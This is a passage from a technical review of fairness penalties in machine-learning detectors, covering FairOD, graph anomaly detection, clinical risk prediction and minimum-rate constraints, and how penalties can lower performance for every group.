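The last term, which Shekhar and colleagues call group fidelity, discourages the detector from reaching parity by careless flagging. It uses *N<sub>v</sub>*, a measure from the evaluation of search engines. Each person contributes 2<sup>*b*</sup> − 1, where *b* is the older detector's score for them, divided by log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *r*), where *r* is their rank under the new detector. *N<sub>v</sub>* is the sum of these contributions divided by the largest possible sum, so it equals 1 when the order has not changed. For example, if three people had older scores of 3, 2 and 1, their values before dividing by the logarithm would be 7, 3 and 1. The original order gives 7/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2, or about 9.4. Swapping the top two people gives 7.9, so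 *N<sub>v</sub>* falls to 0.84, while swapping the bottom two only lowers it to 0.97. The term therefore gives more weight to the top of the ranking, where the flagged people are.

Shekhar and colleagues wanted equal opportunity, but nobody can compute a true-positive rate without labels, so they rely on the older ranking instead.

### Laziness, and who ends up among the flagged

The group-fidelity term targets the "laziness" of random flagging. Shekhar and colleagues describe a worse form, in which a detector flags true outliers in one group and random people in the other. One of their comparison methods, which trains an adversary to strip out group information before detection, came close to this on Synth1. It made the flag rates much more equal, at 5.2% for the large group and 4.0% for the small one. But the AUC was 0.98 in the large group and 0.56, little better than chance, in the small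 group that the method was supposed to help. The ordinary detector's AUC in the small group was 0.92.

Parity also affects what an organisation can learn from the people it flags. Shekhar and colleagues prove, as their Claim 1, that if a detector satisfies parity and its precision exceeds the overall base rate, its precision must exceed the group's own base rate in at least one group. Under parity, the flagged people contain the two groups in the same proportions as the population does. Overall precision is then an average of the groups' precisions, weighted by group size, and the overall base rate is an average of their base rates with the same weights. If precision is higher on average, it has to be higher somewhere. (Without parity this can fail. Flagging random people from the group with the higher base rate beats the overall base rate without beating that group's own.)

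The claim is close to a truism, since any useful detector flags people who are more likely than average to be true cases, but it matters in practice. In the fraud example with moved thresholds, 67% of the flags in group A and 47% of those in group B are frauds, although the base rates are 20% and 10%. A later detector trained only on flagged people would overestimate fraud in both groups and underestimate the ratio between them. Shekhar and colleagues had wanted the flagged population to reflect the true base rates, but dropped this requirement once they had the proof.

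To see what the group-fidelity term contributes, they also trained FairOD without it. Another variant keeps a term for the older ranking but rewards correlation with the older scores across the whole group, without favouring the top. The table gives the results on two of the six data sets, with the large group first in each cell. Average precision is the share of flags that are correct, measured at each true case in the ranking and then averaged. A random ranking scores about 0.05 here.

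| Data | Detector | Flag rate | Group fidelity | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth1 | Ordinary | 2.6% / 12.8% | 1 / 1 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.58 |
| Synth1 | FairOD | 5.0% / 5.0% | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| Synth1 | No fidelity term | 5.0% / 5.3% | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.60 / 0.52 |
| Tweets | Ordinary | 3.7% / 10.2% | 1 / 1 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
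| Tweets | FairOD | 4.9% / 5.3% | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Tweets | No fidelity term | 3.3% / 11.7% | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
| Tweets | Whole-ranking variant | 5.0% / 4.9% | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.06 / 0.10 |

On Synth1, removing the fidelity term had the effect that Shekhar and colleagues expected. Flag rates stayed almost equal, but average precision dropped by about 0.2 in both groups. On most of the other data sets, parity was also comparable to the full version's, but the ranking within groups got worse. On the tweets, however, removing the term left a larger flag-rate gap than the ordinary detector's, and the ranking within the small group was worse than chance.

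The last row of the table is more awkward for FairOD. The whole-ranking variant had nearly equal flag rates on the tweets and the best average precision in the small group, but by far the lowest group fidelity, so a developer without labels would have rejected it.

### Choosing α and γ by two label-free numbers

Shekhar and colleagues applied their label-free selection rule (equal flag rates and full group fidelity) to only nine models, combining three values of α (0.01, 0.5 and 0.9) with three of γ (0.01, 0.1 and 1). Those values of α correspond to penalty weights of λ = 99, 1 and 0.11. They tried no weight between 1 and 99, so their search could not have located the point at which a stronger penalty starts to do harm. They also chose the comparison methods' settings by parity alone, which favours lazy models, so the comparison probably exaggerates FairOD's lead in group fidelity.

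A finer grid would not fix the main problem, which is that the selection rule rewards models for keeping the older detector's ranking within each group. If group fidelity is perfect, each group is ranked exactly as the older detector ranked it, so the AUC and average precision within each group are also unchanged. The ideal model under this rule can move flags from one group to the other, but it cannot detect any better within either. If the older detector ranks a group badly, the rule favours models that keep the bad ranking and penalises models that correct it.

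A bad ranking is most likely in the small group. If most of its members have high scores because the autoencoder learned the other group's patterns, their order partly reflects how far each person differs from the other group's norm, which may have little to do with risk. Shekhar and colleagues found that the ordinary detector's average precision was lower in the small group on all six data sets. Its AUC was lower there on only three, so the weakness was mostly at the top of the ranking. On Synth2, another simulated data set, its AUC in the small group was 0.55. FairOD preserved that ranking with a fidelity of 0.92 and reached an AUC of 0.64. A comparison method that edits the features to hide group membership reached 0.71 in the small group and 0.79 in the large one, with a fidelity of only 0.42 in the large group. Its flag rates were less equal than FairOD's, at 4.7% and 6.8%, but it was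 clearly the better detector.

The parity half of the rule also assumes that the base rates are equal. Here the base rate was about 5% in both groups, so a perfect detector would have satisfied parity, and moving towards parity generally brought the flags closer to the true labels. This helps to explain why FairOD detected about as well as the ordinary autoencoder, and sometimes better. Someone with unlabelled data does not know whether the base rates are equal. If they are not, a model can score perfectly on both numbers and still put too many flags in one group. Even with equal base rates, FairOD did not always reach parity. On a data set of credit-card defaults, the ordinary detector flagged 4.5% and 6.4% of the two age groups, and FairOD flagged 4.7% and 6.6%.

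The label-free procedure is reasonable if the base rates are equal and the older detector ranks both groups well, but checking either condition requires labels.

### Raising λ on data with labels

Several later papers withhold labels from the detector during training, then use them to measure how detection changes as λ rises. The results vary a good deal, and much of the variation seems to depend on how closely group membership is linked to what is being detected.

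*Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (Zhang and Davidson, 2021) adapts deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to place normal cases close to a central point and scores new cases by their distance from it. A second network predicts each person's group from the position that the first network assigns. Training rewards the first network when those predictions fail, and λ sets the weight of that reward. In principle, a network that placed everybody exactly on the central point would meet both goals and detect nothing. Zhang and Davidson raised λ from 0.01 to 100 on four data sets, and the groups' flag rates became more equal on all four. AUC fell, usually slightly, on criminal records from COMPAS and on two sets of handwritten digits. It rose on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the "anomalies" were faces that annotators had not rated attractive.

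In CelebA's training set, one sex outnumbered the other four to one, but the test set had equal numbers of men and women among both the normal and the abnormal faces. Sex therefore did not help predict which test faces were abnormal, and the penalty removed a source of error. Random flagging does not explain the fairness gains, because at the default λ of 1 the penalised detector shared 70% of its flags with the unpenalised one on CelebA and 78% on COMPAS. The method still depends partly on labels, since training used only cases known to be normal, and the threshold for comparing flag rates was set using the true number of anomalies.

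In *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*, Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from Reddit and Twitter in which group and label are strongly linked. The groups are left-leaning and right-leaning users, and the true cases are users who post more links to misinformation sites than to real news. These labels come from lists of web domains, so they are proxies as well. Neo and colleagues added fairness penalties to existing detectors that work on graphs, where users are points and their interactions are lines between them. As λ rose, the AUC of one detector, CONAD, fell continuously on the Reddit data, and faster at higher values, while the gap in true-positive rates shrank. A small weight γ on FairOD's group-fidelity term improved AUC, but a large one reduced it. For most of the detectors, plotting AUC against the gap gave roughly a straight line, with detection getting worse as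 fairness improved. Even without a penalty, CONAD's AUC on Reddit was only 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

FairOD's penalty gave the worst trade-off in this benchmark, and Neo and colleagues suspect that the formula has no direct link to group membership. Some algebra supports them. The FairOD paper prints the correlation as

$$\left| \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i - \mu_s\right)\left(\sum_i g_i - \mu_g\right)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_g} \right|$$

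where μ is a mean and σ a measure of spread. With *n* records, each mean is the sum divided by *n*, so the numerator equals (1 − 1/*n*)² times the total of the scores times the size of the group coded as 1. That size never changes. The formula therefore depends on the average and spread of the scores but not on who gets which score, and giving the highest scores to the other group would leave it unchanged. A real correlation multiplies the two deviations for each person before adding them up. Neo and colleagues used the printed formula for their FairOD penalty. They also tested a penalty derived from FairOD's published code, which does multiply person by person, and its trade-off was better. The poor result may reflect a slip in notation more than the method that Shekhar and colleagues actually ran.

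### A blended score that ranks a lottery above a working detector

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection through Disentanglement*, used the same Reddit and Twitter data for a detector called DEFEND. It splits what the network learns about each user into a part related to the group and a part unrelated to it, and rebuilds the user's features mainly from the unrelated part. A penalty on the correlation between outlier score and predicted group, with weight β, plays the role of λ. On Reddit, a β of about 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> cut the gap in true-positive rates by more than 10 percentage points and lowered AUC by nearly 4. Raising β further lowered both. (A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so it is odd that such a tiny weight had any effect. The penalty in the code was presumably on a much larger scale.)

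Detection performance fell much more on the other two data sets. Chang and colleagues give each detector a composite score based on its differences from DEFEND in percentage points, so DEFEND scores zero. The score adds the differences in AUC and in the area under the precision–recall curve (a close relative of average precision), then subtracts the differences in the two fairness gaps. The lottery rows below are not from the paper but follow from its formula and the share of true cases in each data set.

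| Data | Detector | AUC | Precision–recall area | Flag-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | No correlation penalty | 64.5 | 20.4 | 14.0 | 12.5 | −16.6 |
| Reddit | DEFEND | 60.7 | 16.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Reddit | Lottery | 50 | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | −11.4 |
| Twitter | No correlation penalty | 87.6 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 15.3 | −5.7 |
| Twitter | DEFEND | 75.6 | 11.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
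| Twitter | Lottery | 50 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | −29.3 |
| Credit default | No correlation penalty | 67.2 | 35.8 | 18.4 | 21.0 | −12.1 |
| Credit default | DEFEND | 55.4 | 23.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Credit default | Lottery | 50 | 22.1 | 0 | 0 | −3.6 |

On the credit data, the penalty removed most of the detector's advantage over chance, yet the composite score rose sharply. The lottery also scores well above the unpenalised detector on both the credit data and Reddit. All the labels were available, so missing labels were not the cause. Narrowing each gap by a point raises the score as much as gaining a point of AUC, and a detector that starts near chance can lose fewer points of AUC than it can gain from narrower gaps. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy and note that a looser penalty on Twitter gives an AUC of nearly 80% with a gap of about 1.5 points, which looks like a much better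 choice than the model they report.

### When the fairness metric counts correct answers as unfair

A flat detection curve as λ rises does not rule out a trade-off between fairness and detection, because changing another training setting may reveal one. In *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Anomaly Detection*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted a detector to classify a person the same way as a counterfactual version of that person in the other group, with everything that group membership influences changed to match. They measured unfairness as the share of people whose flag changes between the two versions. On simulated data, the only data for which they knew the true counterfactuals, raising λ reduced this share and barely affected Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives true cases and other people equal weight. But a high learning rate in the fairness stage of training greatly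 reduced both, probably because some of the counterfactual people used in training were true anomalies.

In the simulated data, half of the people have a different true label in their counterfactual version, so a perfect detector would change its answer for half of them. Principal component analysis, an older statistical technique, had the highest AUC in the comparison. It changed its answer for 48% of people and therefore had the worst fairness score. Han and colleagues' detector changed its answer for 20%, so it must have been wrong about at least one version of 30% of the people. This is a fault unless the organisation wants to ignore differences in true risk that group membership causes.

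Han and colleagues also retested FairOD and got worse results than the original paper reported. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.58 on the simulated data, compared with 0.96 for a plain autoencoder. It also scored lower than the autoencoder on COMPAS (0.27 against 0.34) and on census records (0.22 against 0.35). Different settings may explain part of the difference between the two papers, and so may the data, since Shekhar and colleagues had equalised the base rates in their real data sets.

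Some recent methods use a simpler counterfactual. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes DECAF-GAD, which flips each user's group label, leaves all other features and connections alone, and penalises any change in part of the reconstruction. A detector that doesn't use the group label passes this check automatically. Yet when Neo and colleagues deleted the label from the Reddit data, the gap in true-positive rates for one detector, VGOD, stayed at 47 percentage points. DECAF-GAD has a separate adversarial term for such indirect information, so the result depends heavily on how the terms are weighted. Wang and colleagues report better fairness with competitive detection, but their objective has four weights. Because only the ratios between the weights matter, a developer has three numbers to choose, and trying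 five values of each would mean training 125 models. Without true labels, the developer would have to choose among those models using proxies.

Deepfake detection is a useful contrast because developers know which training images are fake. In *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions*, Ding, Yi and colleagues (2025) minimise cross-entropy plus λ times a fairness penalty, which compares each demographic group's predictions with everyone's, separately for real and fake images. Because real and fake images are compared separately, a perfect detector has zero penalty even if some groups have a higher proportion of fakes, whereas statistical parity can penalise correct answers. On FaceForensics++, a standard set of real and manipulated videos, their method raised AUC from 92.7% to 97.7% compared with the same network trained without fairness measures. It also reduced the total difference in false-positive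 rates between racial groups from 19.8 to 9.3 points. These gains can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the method also disables the parts of the network most sensitive to demographic group.

Their blended score is also harder to game than DEFEND's composite. It divides the overall AUC by one plus the sum of the groups' deviations from that AUC, so a detector that performs equally badly for every group still gets a low score. Across combinations of race and gender, their detector scores 86.9%, while random guessing would score 50%. But computing the score requires labels for every group.

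## What happens to each group as the penalty grows?

A developer who has labels for every group can measure each group's performance as well as the gap between groups. The gap can shrink because the worse-served group gains, because the better-served group loses, or because both lose but the better-served group loses more. The gap and an overall AUC are not enough to tell these cases apart.

### Six penalties on hospital records

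In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested fairness penalties on neural networks that predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. They used three databases, covering about 199,000 patients at Stanford, 8.1 million people with health insurance and 26,000 intensive-care patients. Pairing each database and outcome with age, sex, or race and ethnicity, where recorded, gave 25 combinations. For each combination, they penalised violations of statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, measured by comparing either the groups' average predictions or their whole distributions of predictions. They trained models with each of these six penalties at ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10.

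Pfohl and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, raising λ on the equal-opportunity and equalised-odds penalties steadily worsened AUC, average precision and cross-entropy in every group. Moving thresholds cannot explain the lower AUC, because a threshold does not change how the model ranks a group's members. The penalised models became worse at telling who was at risk, even within the groups the penalty was supposed to help.

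The parity penalties had more varied effects, sometimes barely changing performance and sometimes improving it for a group. For predicting readmission at Stanford, the unpenalised model's AUC was 0.66 for Black patients and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the other groups. A parity penalty with λ = 3.6 raised the AUC for Black patients to 0.69. But the test set contained only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted, so some of the gain may be luck.

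In one case, even the targeted violation grew. Pfohl and colleagues penalised differences between men and women in equal opportunity, again for readmission at Stanford. The violation was 0.0056 with no penalty and 0.0069 at λ = 10. Both numbers are small, but the strongest penalty did not produce the smallest violation. With age groups, the same kind of penalty cut the violation of parity from 0.041 to 0.001, but AUC and average precision fell sharply in every group. A model that gave almost everyone the same score would produce that pattern.

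Pfohl and colleagues warn that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with methods that impose a constraint directly. They also kept the other training settings that suited the unpenalised model, which probably put the penalised models at a disadvantage. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when a developer adds a penalty and increases it than of how well a fair model could perform at best.

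### How equalised odds can require a lottery

Some of this loss would occur even with perfect training. An ROC curve plots a group's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the AUC is the area under it. Pfohl and colleagues penalised violations of a form of equalised odds that covers all thresholds, which requires the groups' ROC curves to be identical. If one curve lies above the other and the developer cannot raise the lower one, the developer can only make them match by lowering the higher one.

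The same thing can happen at a single operating point. Hardt and colleagues proposed a method that sets a separate threshold for each group without changing the trained model. Weerts and colleagues explain that a threshold selects a point on a group's ROC curve but cannot raise the curve. Where the curves do not cross at a useful point, the method uses two thresholds for the better-served group and decides at random for people whose scores fall between them.

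Take the invented detector that finds 80% of the true cases in group A and 60% in group B, with a false-positive rate of 10% in both. Group A has 200 true cases and 800 other people. Suppose that a strict and a lenient threshold would give these results in group A:

| Rule for group A | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 80% | 10% | 160 | 80 |
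| Strict threshold | 48% | 4% | 96 | 32 |
| Lenient threshold | 96% | 28% | 192 | 224 |
| Lenient for a random quarter, strict for the rest | 60% | 10% | 120 | 80 |

The last rule satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it does so by levelling down. It misses 40 more cases in group A, prevents no false alarms, and leaves group B's results unchanged.

Weerts and colleagues add that the lottery treats identical people differently and makes it hard to give anyone a reason for the decision. The lottery can be defended as affecting only borderline cases, but this defence is weakened because a model's scores may be a poor guide to who is borderline, and the method does not limit how far apart the two thresholds can be. In the example, 48% of group A's true cases depend on the draw.

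### When does a metric stand for fairness?

Weerts and colleagues trace the problem to the choice of metric. They argue that the fairness of a set of decisions depends on why the groups differ and on how a decision affects the person who receives it. They build on a framework by Hertweck and colleagues, which places a "potential space", for people's innate potential, before the construct, observed and decision spaces. Weerts and colleagues add a "utility space" at the end, for the benefit or harm that a decision brings.

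On this account, parity can be justified if the groups have equal innate potential, unjust circumstances caused the present difference between them, and a flag is good for everyone who gets it (or bad for everyone). An interview for a job that all the applicants could do might qualify. Parity can also be justified if the groups have equal base rates but biased measurement makes them look different. Equalised odds fits cases where the records are accurate and the base rates are equal, but the model predicts less well for one group. It may also suit cases where past injustice has raised one group's base rate and gives its members a stronger claim to be spared errors.

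Their disease-detection example shows that parity can do harm when one of these assumptions, that a flag is good for everyone, does not hold. A model decides who receives a preventive treatment for a deadly disease. The treatment has severe side effects, so it benefits only people who would otherwise become ill. Everyone has the same innate risk, but one group gets the disease more often because its members live in areas without affordable, nutritious food. Parity would mean diagnosing fewer people in that group, even though their equal innate risk and unjust circumstances seem to favour parity. Some people who need treatment because of those circumstances would then be denied it.

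In another version, the groups have equal rates of disease, but cases in one group more often have no symptoms, so the best available test misses more of them. Parity in treatment rates then requires the hospital to treat more people in that group without any evidence about which of them would benefit, so many of the additional patients get only the side effects.

Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are highly stylised. The examples show that enforcing a fairness metric can hurt the people it was meant to protect, but not how often this happens.

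### Equality as the default

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) extends the criticism to the whole field. It argues that fairness research has adopted strict egalitarianism "by default", because gaps are easier to measure than welfare. Strict egalitarians value equality for its own sake, regardless of its effect on anyone's welfare. Philosophers have long objected that strict egalitarians must therefore see some good in making people worse off even when nobody gains. A real case is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

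Their main example is a lung-cancer screening model with a lower true-positive rate for Black patients than for white patients. The developer can start by flagging more Black patients with borderline scores. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, and at some point there are too many false alarms to justify flagging more patients. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by removing flags from white patients. This misses more cancers among white patients and does nothing for Black patients.

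A developer can do this unintentionally. A fairness metric requires the groups' rates to match but does not specify the level, which developers usually set by maximising accuracy. Changing the model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these, so the most accurate solution usually lowers one group's rate as well as raising the other's.

The invented fraud detector, with its 200 flags in group A and 100 in group B, illustrates the arithmetic. The developer can reach parity by moving the thresholds to 150 flags each or, by levelling up, at 200 each. Suppose that the 100 extra flags in B find 14 more frauds:

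| | Original | Parity at 150 flags each | Parity at 200 flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds found in A / B | 120 / 60 | 100 / 70 | 120 / 74 |
| People wrongly flagged | 120 | 130 | 206 |
| Investigations | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 87% | 84.4% |

Levelling up finds the most frauds but has the lowest accuracy, below even the 85% of a detector that flags nobody. A developer who asks for parity with the smallest loss of accuracy will therefore get the version that takes flags away from group A.

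Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The gaps narrowed partly because the better-off group's rates fell. The researchers concede that these results do not show whether the losses were necessary to help the other group. They also cite worse results from computer vision, where Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true-positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

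Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down may be justified if it removes an unfair advantage in a competition for scarce goods, or if it serves as a temporary protest. For example, an Oregon county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a lawsuit over same-sex couples left the validity of the state's marriage law unsettled. Neither justification applies to detecting cancer, because finding one patient's tumour does not normally prevent a doctor from finding another's.

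### When one group's loss is another's gain

Weerts and colleagues point out that if an employer can interview only a limited number of people, wrongly rejecting a candidate from one group benefits someone in the other, who gets the interview instead. The employer still loses a good candidate.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found this kind of exchange to be typical of tabular data (records in rows and columns). They tested eight fairness methods on 32 tasks with one protected attribute and 12 with two, running each method 20 times on each task. The tasks were built from five data sets covering income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. In these tasks, a flag was a favourable outcome, such as a prediction of good credit.

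Across the 256 combinations of a method and a single-attribute task, the unprivileged group's flag rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%. The privileged group's flag rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. True-positive rates rose for the unprivileged group in 55% of cases and fell for the privileged group in 51%. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, for five of the methods.

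| Method | True-positive rate, privileged / unprivileged | False-positive rate, privileged / unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −4.9 / +4.3 | 0.0 / +0.6 |
| Reweighting the training data | −5.8 / +5.5 | −4.3 / +3.8 |
| Adjusting outputs to equalise error rates | −4.3 / +2.5 | −1.1 / +5.7 |
| FairSMOTE (adds synthetic records) | −3.5 / +8.1 | −3.5 / +5.0 |
| FairMask (replaces the recorded group with a predicted one) | −1.4 / +1.5 | −2.0 / +1.6 |

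Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum. That description fits reweighting, where the average gains and losses nearly cancel, but not FairSMOTE, where the unprivileged group gained more than twice as much as the privileged group lost. The method that adjusts outputs looks much worse, because it raised the unprivileged group's false-positive rate by more than twice as much as its true-positive rate. Given the rates before the adjustment, flagging extra people at random would have done about as well.

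These results don't necessarily contradict those of Pfohl and colleagues, who found losses in every group, because the two studies measured different things. A group's true-positive rate can rise simply because the model flags more of its members, even if it ranks them no better than before, or worse. In Chen and colleagues' study the false-positive rates usually rose too, so much of the gain probably came from flagging more people. That is still a gain for someone applying for credit, but it may not be for a patient facing a harmful treatment.

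Chen and colleagues found that larger improvements in the fairness metrics went with larger losses for the privileged group and larger gains for the unprivileged one, although they did not vary a penalty weight. With two protected attributes, the least privileged of the four groups usually gained and the most privileged usually lost. Chen and colleagues suggest that vision models behave differently because they make almost no errors on their training data and are therefore prone to generalise badly. The tabular models had an average training error of 9%.

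They also applied MirrorFair, the strongest of the eight methods, to the unprivileged group alone. Compared with applying it to everyone, this gave the privileged group a significantly higher flag rate in 19 of the 32 tasks, with almost no change for the unprivileged group. Accuracy was about the same in 28 tasks. There was roughly one extra favourable decision per 100 people, which may be a drawback where places are limited. Yet the gap in flag rates was significantly worse in 16 tasks and better in only one. A developer choosing between the two versions by the gap would therefore usually pick the one that lowers the privileged group's flag rate with almost no benefit to the unprivileged group.

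### Recent results from medical imaging

Medical images are a harder test than tabular data because the models are larger and some groups have few cases. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 3,300 eye scans and 82,282 chest X-rays. The paper's own penalty targets the group whose patients with the condition get the lowest predicted probabilities and the group whose patients without it get the highest. It pushes the model to separate those patients from patients with the opposite diagnosis. In the table, an unfairness of zero means every group has the same true-positive and false-positive rates.

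| Method | Eye scans: unfairness | Change in AUC | Chest X-rays: unfairness | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| Extra weight on the worst-served group | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Removing group information | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
| Kurian and colleagues' penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

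The best method here also reduced AUC the least, probably because its penalty can't be satisfied by flagging patients at random. Random flagging satisfies an ordinary equalised-odds penalty, but it doesn't separate sick patients from healthy ones, which this method's penalty requires. However, these figures are ratios between groups and an overall AUC, and a ratio can improve through levelling down.

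Other imaging results show that gaps between groups can be similar or small even when performance is poor. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies and found no significant difference between them in how widely AUC varied across groups. The AUC of the worst-served group did differ significantly, and it was clearly lowest under one strategy. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tested models that write reports on chest X-rays and found that several had small gaps because they performed poorly for everyone. An adversarial fairness method scored 9.36 on a measure of clinical report quality, compared with 34.32 for the paper's own method.

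### Minimum rates and worst-group objectives

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a floor, which they call a minimum rate constraint. Every group must have a true-positive rate (or flag rate, or precision) of at least *k*. For true-positive rates, the equivalent penalty would be

$$R = \sum_g \max(0,\; k - \text{TPR}_g)$$

Making a group worse off can never reduce this penalty. Minimax objectives have the same advantage. They minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

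$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and *L<sub>g</sub>* for the average loss in group *g*. If two groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.5, worsening the first to 0.5 closes the gap but leaves the maximum where it was, so training has no reason to do it.

On a data set of census incomes, Mittelstadt and colleagues gradually raised the minimum flag rate for both groups. The lower group's rate climbed until it met the other group's, and then both rose together. For the same gap between groups, raising the minimum usually lowers accuracy more than ordinary parity does. The loss was large at high minimums because more than three quarters of the people in the data had negative labels. These results come from the training data and would be less tidy on new data.

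A model can also meet a floor on true-positive rates without getting better at detection. Flagging 70% of people at random gives every group a true-positive rate of about 70%, and flagging everyone satisfies any floor. The floor therefore needs a limit on false positives or on total flags. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* accepts more false positives to find missed cancers, and recommends the approach where follow-up carries little risk and a person reviews each case. In bowel-cancer screening, for instance, a specialist nurse assesses patients before a colonoscopy. Where a false positive leads to a dangerous treatment, the same floor could do more harm than good.

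Small groups make floors expensive to guarantee. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, work out how far above the floor a detector must score on validation data to be reasonably sure of meeting it on new patients:

$$p_{\min} = k + z\sqrt{k(1-k)\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of true cases in the validation data and the new data, and *z* is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. With a floor of 70%, the detector has to find 85% of the validation cases if each set has 50 cases, but only 75% if each has 500. The smallest groups therefore need the largest margin, which usually means more false alarms.

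Rystrøm and colleagues also show why a floor on each group's detection rate can be easier to meet than a limit on the gap between groups. They combine several models by majority vote and prove that, under certain conditions, the vote finds at least as large a share of each group's true cases as the models do on average, so if every model meets the floor, the vote does too. The gap between groups may still widen, because some groups gain more than others, and a fairness metric based on the gap would then worsen.

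Minimax training has a different weakness. It prioritises the worst-served group even when doing so cannot improve that group's results. If the group has too little data, adding data may work better. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that pretraining on synthetic images, without a fairness penalty, reduced the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 0.051 to 0.038 on one chest X-ray data set. However, the confidence intervals overlap.

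Sometimes a model serves a group poorly because the labels are wrong. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* describes a model that predicted only 48% of events in neurological patients, its worst-served group. Neither recalibrating the scores for each group nor training separate models helped. The likely cause was that events were defined using an arterial-pressure threshold that did not suit these patients. Raising the threshold by 10 mmHg increased their true-positive rate to 63% and nearly halved the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, though results for respiratory patients became slightly worse. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because changing the threshold changes which events are counted. Still, a larger λ would only have pushed the model harder to fit the old definition.

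## Why can the penalty fall while the model becomes no fairer?

Even with better labels and a better-chosen fairness metric, the penalty can shrink while the gap between groups stays the same or widens. This can happen because training lowers a surrogate for the metric, because it uses a limited sample of people, or because its step-by-step search ends at a poor solution.

### Equal average scores, unequal flag rates

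A flag is a step function of the score, so training needs a smooth surrogate. A common one is the covariance between score and group. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) restates a proof that this covariance equals the difference between the groups' average scores, times a constant that depends only on the group sizes. Zero covariance therefore means only that the average scores match, as with FairOD's correlation penalty.

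Suppose a detector scores 100 people in each of two groups and flags anyone who scores above 0.5. In group A, 20 people score 0.9 and 80 score 0.2. The table shows what happens if training changes only group B's scores.

| | No penalty | Penalised, first version | Penalised, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in B | 10 at 0.9, 90 at 0.1 | 10 at 0.7, 90 at 0.3 | 40 at 0.4, 60 at 0.3 |
| Average score in A / B | 0.34 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
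| Size of covariance | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag rate in A / B | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% |

Both penalised versions have a perfect surrogate value. The first achieves this mostly by raising the scores of people who stay well below the threshold, which doesn't change who is flagged, while the second doubles the gap.

Another weakness of covariance, which correlation doesn't share, is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Many networks output a logit and flag anyone who scores above zero. Multiplying every logit by 0.1 would cut the covariance by 90% without changing any flags. The fit term normally discourages shrinking the logits, because it makes good predictions less confident, but the term's influence weakens as λ grows.

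Such penalties can still work. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) measured unfairness at the decision boundary, where scores turn into flags, and applied the measure to two simple kinds of classifier. They reported fine-grained control over fairness, often with little loss of accuracy. Average scores and flag rates often move together, but one can change without the other.

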